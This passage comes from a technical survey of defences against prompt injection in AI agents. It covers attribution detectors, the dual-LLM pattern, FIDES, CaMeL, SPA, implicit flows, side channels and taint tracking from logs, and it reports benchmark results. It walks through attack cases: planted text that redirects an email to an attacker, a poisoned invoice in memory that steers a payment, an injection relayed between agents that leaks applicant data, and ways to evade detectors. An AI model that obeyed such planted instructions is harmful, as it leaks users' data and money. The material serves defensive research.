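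Xu and colleagues give an extreme case in which the input completely determines the outcome but a gradient method assigns it almost no influence. The score for "approve" is 20u and the score for "reject" is 0, where u is a number from the input. At u = 1, the model approves with near certainty, and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to u is about 0.00000004. At u = −1, the model rejects.

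Models are often this confident when a program asks them for a short decision. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, left less than 1% of the probability for other tokens in one in five of its outputs. On the most confident fifth of outputs from four models, the better version of GIF distinguished inputs that reached the output from those that did not, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75.

Deleting an input and checking whether the output changes avoids this problem, since removing the value that decided the outcome usually changes it. But deletion fails when inputs repeat the same information. Suppose two emails both say that a meeting has moved to room 12, and the assistant passes this on. If the harness deletes either email, the model can still get the room number from the other, so each email appears to have had no influence even though the number came only from those two emails. When Xu and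 colleagues added two extra copies of a value to their prompts, the AUROC of single deletions fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

This weakness matters in practice because an attacker who can send one email can usually send two. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid it by removing all the untrusted documents together. If a trusted document also gives the room number, the model can get the number from that document, so the trusted label is correct.

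### Learning which attention counts

Sightline also uses attention, because attention marks the routes information can take. Xu and colleagues proved, again with a computer-checked proof, that a small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only if some later position attends to that input. They also proved that the amount of attention alone doesn't show whether an input affects the output. A model can attend strongly to a piece of text, such as a separator between two documents, without using it. Text that receives almost no attention can still determine the output, because different text in the same place might have received a great deal.

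Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that an output used an input. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier text, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. For every head, Sightline records the average attention from the output to an input, the strongest attention at any point, and the input's share of the output's attention to the whole prompt. A logistic regression combines these 3,456 numbers into one score. Xu and colleagues trained it on calls labeled by a majority vote of three large models, which read the prompt and the output.

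The harness removes an input's label if its score falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score:

1. Take, say, 999 repository families that the training did not use.
2. From each family, pick at random one input that did reach an output, and note its score.
3. Sort the 999 scores and set the threshold at the tenth lowest.

If a new family resembles the others and an input is picked from it in the same way, that input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The chance that the score falls below the threshold and Sightline misses a true flow is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for n families and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

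When set to miss 1% of true flows, Sightline missed about 1% on programs it had not seen. It pruned 43.9% to 65.6% of spurious flows, depending on the model. Spurious flows are inputs that never reached the output but whose labels the conservative merge attaches anyway. The best competing method on each model pruned 22.4% to 37.7%. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It can use a small open model to analyse a closed model's calls.

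The gain is modest in ordinary applications, because only about 130 of every 1,000 inputs don't reach the output. Sightline would correctly remove the labels of 57 to 85 of those, and wrongly remove the labels of about 9 of the other 870.

Xu and colleagues replayed 120 steps from AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was attacked. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of true flows, averaged over runs. GIF removed at most 15.7% of the label creep. An integrity policy that used Sightline's labels blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. The policy blocks a call if any untrusted input keeps its label, so a missed flow does not always let an attack through. But with only 34 calls, the true share of attack calls that get through could still be as high as 8.4%, at 95% confidence.

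### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new program could just as well have been one of the 999. An attacker can violate this assumption by searching for text that falls in the missed 1% and then sending it every time.

Xu and colleagues' proof shows that text can, in principle, decide an output while receiving very little attention. They found no such text in their data. On Qwen3-8B, each of 11,746 true flows received at least 1% of the attention of 11 or more heads. But nobody had written those inputs to evade Sightline. An attacker who obtained the detector could practise against it, using an open model to stand in for a closed one.

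Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is an average and depends on exchangeability, so they tested how well it holds up. They calibrated on whole repository families, to avoid counting many similar calls from one project as independent evidence, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With a stricter threshold, which keeps the miss rate within 1% for at least nine in ten calibration sets, Sightline still pruned 33.7% to 58.0% of spurious flows. When they calibrated on one collection of programs and tested on another, the miss rate stayed near 1% and Sightline pruned between 43.8% and 60.1% of spurious flows.

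This is good evidence that the miss rate holds across ordinary differences between programs, but little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The AgentDojo experiment included attacks, but they targeted the agent rather than Sightline, and the calibration runs contained similar attacks.

The guarantee is therefore most useful against honest mistakes, such as an assistant that puts Priya's sales figures in the wrong email. Nobody is deliberately exploiting Sightline's misses in those cases, so the average miss rate describes the risk fairly. Against an attacker, a harness could use Sightline to screen inputs quickly, then regenerate the output without the inputs Sightline had cleared, as Siddiqui and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues do with their own methods. A miss would then reduce the output's quality somewhat instead of letting hostile text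 through under a trusted label, but the harness would need a second generation whenever the label improved.

Even a perfect method would unblock only two of Alex's three emails. The message to Marco includes opening hours from the web page, so its correct label is untrusted and the integrity policy still blocks it.

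## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Alex had already decided to send the message to Marco, and the web page contributed only the opening hours. The basic agent loop can't use this difference because it gives every part of a call the label of the whole conversation. If the model that chooses the calls never reads the page, the harness can label each part separately. A policy can then require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body of the email.

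### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the calls and passes material between the models. If Alex asks for a summary of the latest email, the run goes like this:

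1. The planning model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores the text in a variable named `$VAR1`.
2. The planning model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer in `$VAR2`.
3. The planning model writes a reply to Alex that contains the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

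The planning model receives the two names but neither of the texts they refer to. A hostile email can still take over the quarantined model and make it write a false summary, but that model has no tool for forwarding anything.

The summary also has to stay hidden from the planning model, because the email could make the quarantined model repeat the injection in its answer. Willison allows an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is in the set before showing it to the planning model.

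Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". An assistant built this way is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to trick the user into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

### Hiding only what would change the label

Costa and colleagues combined this pattern with labels in a design named FIDES. It hides a piece of data only if the data would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planning model can still read everything else:

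1. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares the label of each field, such as an email's sender or body, with the label of the conversation.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive, the harness moves the field into a variable, together with its label, and puts the variable's name in the conversation. Other fields stay visible.
3. The planning model writes its next call, using variable names as arguments where it needs the hidden data.
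4. The harness replaces the names with the stored contents, checks the call against the policy using each argument's own label, and executes it if it passes.

Suppose Alex's assistant again fetches the restaurant's page first. The page's text goes into a variable and the conversation stays trusted, so the emails to Dana and Priya can go out. For Marco's email, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the opening hours into another variable, then puts that variable's name in the body. The choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, and only the body is untrusted. A policy that ignores the body's integrity label allows the email, so all three messages go out, compared with none under the basic loop. Whoever controls the page can still give Marco the wrong hours.

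Sometimes the planning model needs information from a variable. It can open the variable with the `inspect` tool, but the conversation then takes on the label of the contents. It can also send the quarantined model a question and specify the format of the answer. Constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the quarantined model generate only tokens that fit it.

FIDES includes the format in the answer's label. The formats form a lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry:

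yes/no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. An answer taken from a public web page might have the label (untrusted, public, yes/no). A policy can let the planning model act on such an answer while refusing free text with the same integrity label, because one bit cannot encode an instruction. An attacker may still control which answer comes back.

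### Three tasks

Costa and colleagues explain the design with three requests, each involving the three latest emails in a mailbox. Their policy for these examples counts a call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. An ordinary agent violates the policy in all three cases, because it reads the emails before it sends a message or creates an event. With FIDES, the calls are roughly as follows, where `ask` puts a question to the quarantined model and a name with `#` is a variable:

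```
Forward the emails to Dana
    read_emails(3)                                -> #emails
    send_message(Dana, #emails)

Send Dana a summary of the emails
    read_emails(3)                                -> #emails
    ask(#emails, "Summarise", free text)          -> #summary
    send_message(Dana, #summary)

Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting
    read_emails(3)                                -> #emails
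    ask(#emails, "Any meeting request?", yes/no)  -> #answer
    inspect(#answer)                              -> yes
    ask(#emails, "Extract the details", event)    -> #event
    create_event(#event)
```

The planning model can have the emails forwarded or summarised without seeing their contents. A hostile email can still make the summary wrong, for example by instructing the quarantined model to leave it empty, but the injection cannot change who receives the summary or cause any other call.

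The calendar request is different because the right calls depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is d. A task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with its final answer, works whatever the data is, and data-dependent if none does. Forwarding and summarising emails are data-independent if we treat a variable's name as the argument, since the same calls work for any three emails.

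To handle the calendar request correctly, the planning model needs at least one bit of information from the emails. Suppose one mailbox contains a request to meet on Friday at 3 pm and another does not. The correct run creates an event for the first mailbox and stops for the second. If the emails stay hidden, the planning model receives the same conversation in both cases, consisting of Alex's request and the name `#emails`. A model that responds the same way to the same conversation must get one of the two cases wrong. One bit that distinguishes the cases is enough, because the quarantined model can fill in the date and the participants without showing them to the planning model.

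Strictly speaking, opening the yes-or-no answer violates the policy, because the answer came from untrusted emails. The designer has to allow an exception for answers that can carry so little information. The exception lets anyone who can email Alex trigger the creation of a calendar event and choose its details, but not trigger a bank transfer or the deletion of a file.

### A plan written before any data arrives

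Hiding untrusted text from the planning model does not protect the values that the quarantined model extracts from it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identified this gap in the two-model pattern, and Willison acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

To adapt their example, suppose Alex asks the assistant to send Marco the document he requested at the last meeting. Marco's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model sees only a variable name, so it makes exactly the calls Alex wanted, but with the wrong address, and the document goes to the attacker.

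Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, deals with this in two steps. First, the planning model writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, using the user's request and the tool descriptions but no retrieved data. For Alex's request, the program might be:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask(notes, "Marco's email address")
title    = ask(notes, "Document that Marco requested")
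document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Second, an interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records. Here `address` comes from `notes`, so its record shows that whoever wrote the notes could have chosen the address. A policy for `send_email` can block the call or require Alex to confirm an unfamiliar address.

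In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each of these policies is a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason. One policy allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request. Parts of one result can have different records. For example, only the user and the people invited may read a calendar event, and the event's description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

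CaMeL can also improve privacy. The planning model never receives the user's data, so neither does the company that runs it. The quarantined model does process the data, but extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer may be good enough.

### Choosing calls one at a time or all at once

The two designs differ mainly in when they fix the plan. FIDES chooses each call after it receives the trusted parts of earlier results, while CaMeL chooses all of them in advance. For the calendar request, a CaMeL program contains a branch that creates an event if the quarantined model answers yes. The interpreter evaluates the branch, so the planning model doesn't need to receive the answer.

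An attacker who controls the data can influence which branch CaMeL takes, but cannot add a call that the program doesn't contain. In FIDES, the planning model may open a variable that contains an injection and then request any tool, so safety depends on the policy check that follows.

But a program can only handle situations that its author foresaw. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) examined harmless tasks that agents failed under CaMeL. Most failures came from fixing the plan early, for example when a result showed that another call was needed but the program didn't include it. In other cases, a tool had no data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program had no step to check for this, so it continued with the wrong data.

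The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the result itself, but a CaMeL program has to be written to pick out the right fields before any result exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the formats to all the tool descriptions.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because a button may be missing or a window may open unexpectedly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans need about ten times as many calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo's tasks. About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, larger commercial models retained at most 57% of their usual performance.

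### Text that comes back later

Both designs protect the planning model during one request, but untrusted text can also reach it through the agent's memory. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has planted an instruction and an account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. If the stored invoice enters Tuesday's conversation, the instruction can take effect then. Even if the planning model never sees the invoice, the agent may still pay the attacker's account.

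SPA extends labels and advance planning across requests:

1. The planning model receives the user's request, the list of tools and a description of each stored result. The description covers the result's format, its purpose, its meaning and the request that produced it, but not its contents. The planning model wrote the purpose and meaning itself when it planned the earlier request.
2. The planning model writes one complete plan.
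3. A checker goes through the plan, works out the labels and tests every call against the policies. If any call fails, SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool runs.
4. An interpreter executes the plan exactly as written, and SPA stores the results with their labels for later requests.

On Tuesday, the plan retrieves the invoice, which still has its untrusted label. The policy requires trusted input for payments, so the checker rejects the plan. The planning model doesn't get a second attempt, because it could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

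To make this check possible, SPA uses a much smaller language than CaMeL. A plan can only retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch or loop. The checker runs before the real data arrives, so it has to label data by the tool that returns it. An email from Priya gets the same label as one from an outsider if the same tool returns both.

SPA has an optional mode meant to protect against suppliers who plant instructions in a tool's description. In this mode, the planning model works with imaginary tools based on the user's request, and another step matches them to the installed tools. In tests with a small model, this matching failed in about three quarters of the runs.

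Untrusted text can also reach a planning model through another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinating program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read an injection that had come from the database and added a call that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

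Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction that the receiving planning model can read, and it must not depend on any tool's output. Everything else is passed in variables that keep their records of sources and readers.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all of these designs on AgentDojo or versions of it. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and about 35 attacker goals, and each attack run pairs one task with one goal.

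Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, it carried out 21 injections, averaged over five runs, compared with 152 for the ordinary agent. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model could open untrusted variables and act on them. FIDES carried out no injections with the checks on, and neither did a version that could never open variables, even without checks.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when not under attack. The bottom row gives the percentage of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data-independent.

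| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, checks (GPT-4o) | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary agent, checks (o1) | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, checks (o1) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| Data-independent tasks | 95.0 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 |

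FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, by an average of 8 percentage points across the four settings with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model. Travel is the exception, because the policies let the ordinary agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted text. GPT-4o also often mixed up variable names or opened variables unnecessarily, and o1 did better.

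The bottom row suggests how much a better model could still gain. In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 completed about as many tasks as there are data-independent ones, although not necessarily the same tasks. Many of the remaining banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. In the workspace setting, the gap of about 30 points comes mostly from how the model handles the tools.

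Costa and colleagues left the fixed-format answers out of these tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The table therefore doesn't show how many data-dependent tasks those answers would recover, or how much an attacker could do with one bit.

Nikolaou and colleagues reran the 97 tasks on CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 49. It blocked at least 17 others, and in 22 cases the program did not do what the user had asked. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Their own agent, with its label checks always on, completed about as many as CaMeL without policies and withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks.

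Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models but without policies, so their figures show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from older models. The share fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but only from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5, and no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL.

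CaMeL also reduced task completion less for the stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This may be because better planners foresee more of what can go wrong. Still, 13 points is a large loss if the model already resists nearly every attack in the test, so the case for using CaMeL with such models depends on its protection against attacks that the test leaves out.

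SPA's results show the same conflict between safety and usefulness. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, four of 949 attacks succeeded when SPA planned in advance without checking labels. The label checks stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA rejected about half of all plans, typically because they used a tool's untrusted output as input to a more sensitive tool. When the researchers split the tasks into sequences of two to five requests, the checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%.

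### What a fixed set of attacks can show

AgentDojo's attacks stay the same whatever defence they face. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that fixed attacks can make defences that examine wording look stronger than they are. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 8.2% of new attacks generated against the filter succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed attacks achieved with no filter. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

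Rewording an injection does not help against a label check, because the check's result does not depend on the text. Fixed attacks are still useful for finding mistakes in how a system applies its labels. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, for example, every attack that got past CaMeL had passed from one agent to another inside an instruction. Benchmarks are also useful for comparing how many tasks different designs complete, if the tasks resemble the work people want done.

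However, a benchmark reveals only the weaknesses that its attacks exploit. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* used AgentDojo's simulated settings to test a different class of attack, which can succeed without changing the agent's overall plan. CaMeL let 23.1% of these attacks through with its policies on.

The automatic scoring also makes mistakes. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real injection. One kind of error is to count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden tool, even if the harness refuses to run it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another, in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for a rival hotel. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews, but the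 benchmark counted the attack as successful because the rival's name appeared in the answer.

To measure how much SPA gains from hiding stored results from the planning model, its developers also ran a version that showed them. With label checks off in both versions, the rate of successful attacks rose only from 0.3% to 0.6% when the results were shown. The developers don't conclude that showing stored results is safe, because the benchmark's injections target the current request and few would affect a later one.

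## Leaks through decisions, timing and memory

An agent can give away a secret without sending any of it. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to plan Friday around Priya's confidential sales preview. If the company has met its sales target, the assistant should ask a caterer whether they are free. If not, it should ask a training firm the same question. Written as a program, the request looks like this:

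```
figures = read_file("sales preview")
met     = ask(figures, "Was the target met?", yes/no)
if met:
    send_email(to=caterer, body="Are you free on Friday?")
else:
    send_email(to=trainer, body="Are you free on Friday?")
```

The message and both addresses are public, and no sales figure leaves the company. But someone who knows the plan and sees which of the two firms got the email can tell whether the company met its target, which is one bit of information.

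This is an implicit flow, because the secret influences which action the agent takes, but the agent doesn't copy or transform it into the action's content. The basic labelled loop catches this flow because it gives every part of a call the label of the whole conversation, so it refuses both emails once the model has read the answer. A harness that labels each argument only by the data copied into it labels the text as public and sends the email.

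### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones. Its definition compares states of the stored data, which in this example includes the two firms' mailboxes. Two states d₁ and d₂ are equivalent, written d₁ ≡ d₂, if all their public data is the same, even if their secrets differ. Now fix one path through the run, meaning one particular sequence of steps, and let g(d) be the state after taking that path from d. A run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every path it can take,

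d₁ ≡ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≡ g(d₂)

Noninterference is stricter because it compares whole runs, whichever path each one takes. If run(d) is the final state, the condition is

d₁ ≡ d₂ implies run(d₁) ≡ run(d₂)

Suppose the company met its target in state d₁ and missed it in state d₂. The path that emails the caterer puts the same message in the caterer's mailbox from either state, and the other path does the same for the training firm, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. But the run from d₁ emails the caterer and the run from d₂ emails the training firm, so the program violates noninterference.

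| Program | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Email the sales figure to the caterer | violated | violated |
| Email the caterer or the training firm, depending on the figure | satisfied | violated |
| Email the caterer, whatever the figure | satisfied | satisfied |

Both properties have a version for integrity, with untrusted data in place of secrets. If a plan contains two calls and a hostile email determines which one runs, the plan violates noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their multi-CaMeL system allows it.

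Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for their agents. It would essentially forbid every call with public effects after any call that may have read a secret. Alex's assistant could not check a private calendar and then book a table, because the booking would reveal to the restaurant that Alex is free at eight. It could not read the inbox and then send a supplier even a one-word answer. In such tasks, the right action depends on private data, and the recipient is often supposed to learn something from it. Costa and colleagues therefore settle for explicit secrecy, as TaintDroid and web browsers did before them.

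### Counts, errors and delays

A side channel is an observable feature of a run, such as its duration, that carries information although nobody meant it to. Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network packets out of their proof. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three side channels that CaMeL's data-flow checks do not close:

- **Counts:** if a program makes one harmless web request for each item in a confidential list, the server's log shows how long the list is.
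- **Errors:** if a step fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals one bit.
- **Delays:** if the amount of work depends on a secret, so does the time until the next visible action.

To limit what the number of requests reveals, Tallam and Miller suggest combining the requests into one or capping the repetitions. A program can return errors as ordinary values, so that it continues the same way after success or failure. To hide delays, it can always wait for the longest possible time. They don't test these remedies, and the last would make an agent much slower, since a query to a language model can take anywhere from a second to minutes.

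### What CaMeL's interpreter misses

CaMeL would block the Friday program, because its interpreter also records the condition under which a call runs. However, Garby and colleagues found that it misses some less direct dependences. A program can use a secret to decide whether to change a variable, then use that variable in a later decision. CaMeL marks the variable as confidential only if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though the secret is why it didn't change. The later decision can then have public effects without triggering a check. This is an old problem. Garby and colleagues credit the original example to Fenton, and Denning later rewrote it as conventional program code. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text in CaMeL made the result trusted.

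Retries can also leak secrets. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure, and no labels cover that loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each success or failure can reveal one bit. Most guarantees in this field allow one such bit per run, but each retry can reveal a different one, so the total depends on how many attempts the harness allows. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, which reduces the leak but provides no formal guarantee.

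These are faults in one implementation, and developers can repair them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL on the same interpreter and accept that their system inherits the missed dependencies. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through retries.

### What ordinary browsing reveals

When an agent researches a question on the web, the links it opens depend on what the user asked. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a website's owner can infer about the question from those choices. In the paper's threat model, the attacker runs one site and has placed a link to it on a page that the agent visits. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and can't observe the agent's visits to other sites. The attacker's site offers references on several subjects, and the agent opens whichever suits its task. Each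 choice reveals only a few bits, but further pages can offer narrower choices that reveal more.

When the agent chose among four references on clearly different subjects, the attacker could tell from the choice which one matched the agent's task in 93.8% of the trials where the agent responded. Inferring this from the timing of requests worked in 58.6%. With 16 references, the success rate from observing choices fell to 50%, or 13% if the subjects overlapped, so an attacker learns more from a series of small choices than from a single large one.

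Liang and colleagues then tested four agents, including Codex, on 500 questions from the StackExchange websites and 378 turns of conversation with 26 user personas. They scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall (the share of true items that the system reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the users, such as where they lived. Four existing defences, including FIDES, each changed the scores by less than 0.03. The requests contain no private text for a filter to detect. FIDES could hardly have protected the questions anyway, because its threat model treats the user's messages as public.

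These scores measure what leaks after an agent has reached such a site, not how often it would reach one. The researchers placed their links on pages that the agents had visited in trial runs. The score for the StackExchange questions also leaves out the 6% of runs in which the agent made no usable choice.

Liang and colleagues propose a defence that applies the idea of noninterference to this one channel. The harness downloads a set of pages chosen independently of the private context, and the agent picks from the local copies, where the site's owner can't see its choices. This lowered both scores to 0.39 without extra queries to the model. Some information still leaked, and the harness has to download pages that the agent never uses.

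### Labelling the decision

A harness can track implicit flows by labelling decisions as well as data. It keeps a control-context label, usually called the program-counter label or pc, which is the join of the labels of everything that determined whether the current step runs. *SPA* uses it when it checks a plan in advance:

1. The pc starts with the label of the user's request.
2. At a branch, the checker joins the pc with the label of the condition and uses the result for the steps on both sides, since it can't know which side will run.
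3. At a loop, the checker joins the pc with the label of the list that the loop goes through.
4. After the branch or loop, the pc returns to its earlier value.

A step with inputs x₁, …, xₙ then has the label

pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

In the Friday program, `met` is confidential, so both emails are confidential too, and SPA rejects the plan before the plan sends anything. SPA's rule for loops covers the case where a server log shows the length of a confidential list. SPA's language also rules out the dependence that CaMeL misses, because a plan can't use a variable outside the branch that created it.

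SPA can examine both sides of a branch because it has the whole plan before the run starts. The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents that Garby and colleagues designed, can't do this because a model may write new code during a run. It therefore has a stricter rule, which stops the run if code with a confidential pc would change anything with a public label, including the conversation with the model. Raising the changed item's label instead would not prevent a leak. The label would rise only if the branch ran, so otherwise the item would still be public and its unchanged value would reveal the secret.

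Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that every program in their language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of noninterference. Because language models are random, the definition compares probabilities. Suppose two starting states differ only in their secrets, and μ and ν are the probabilities of each publicly visible result from those states. Then μ and ν must be compatible, meaning that some third set of probabilities adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result. If the program always finishes from both states, μ and ν must be identical.

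The guarantee allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities a and b, half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and ν is at most (a + b)/2. For example, if a run fails to finish 10% of the time with one secret and never with the other, the bound is 0.05. An observer who notices that a run has stopped without finishing can still learn up to one bit. The proof covers only the results of a run, not its timing.

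Such strict tracking makes an agent harder to build. If a program fails after reading untrusted data, the error message is untrusted, and so is any corrected program that the model writes in response. The agent that Garby and colleagues built therefore tries its program in a simulated environment until the program works, and only then runs it on real data.

The agent also needs exceptions, in which its program deliberately marks an untrusted value as trusted. On Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75.0% of harmless banking runs with exceptions and 62.5% without them. On MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 64.6% and 54.2%. The uncertainty is large because the test had only 16 different tasks, but some tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which the labels prevent unless there is an exception.

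Exceptions also explain both attacks that succeeded against this agent. In each, the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. The label checks were tested less than the total of 1,296 attacked runs suggests. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan would never contain the calls that the attack needed. Only 423 runs used the remaining combinations.

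SPA's tests don't show what the pc alone costs, because the researchers switched all its label checks on or off together.

### Labels that disappear between sessions

Suppose the assistant saves Priya's sales preview to its notes on Monday, and the harness keeps labels only while the session is running. When the session ends, the note loses its label. On Thursday, a new session retrieves the note as ordinary text and can put the figures in a report for Marco. Neither session looks suspicious by itself, since the first ends with a saved note and the second begins with the agent reading its own notes. Text from a hostile web page can lose its untrusted label in the same way.

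The remedy is to save the label with the text, as SPA does. The agent still used its memory in tests with sequences of requests, where later plans retrieved an available result in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without. But if an agent saves its notes through an outside tool that stores only text, there may be no place to store the label. To be safe, the harness then has to treat everything the tool returns as both untrusted and confidential.

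### Reconstructing flows from logs

If a harness did not track a flow during the run, an auditor may still be able to find it afterwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's logs for flows from sources to sinks:

1. It builds a provenance graph, in which each node is a tool call and each link records that data from one call may have reached another. It saves the graph between sessions and stores labels with the agent's memories, so it can connect Thursday's report to Monday's file.
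2. For each call to a sink, it compares the arguments with the text of every source connected to that call. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. To compare meanings, it converts each text into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. It repeats this comparison with short passages, in case only one paragraph of a long page reached the call.
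3. If it finds no match, it applies a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, it reports an implicit flow.

The counterfactual test can find flows that leave no trace in the arguments, such as when a web page leads an agent to use a different tool. But its result is a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so, like deleting single inputs, it can miss the influence of two emails that both urge the same call.

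Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. They ran the agents on GPT-4.1 mini and compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES. The last row of the table is a calculation added for comparison.

| | Flows found | Flows missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
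| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.667 |

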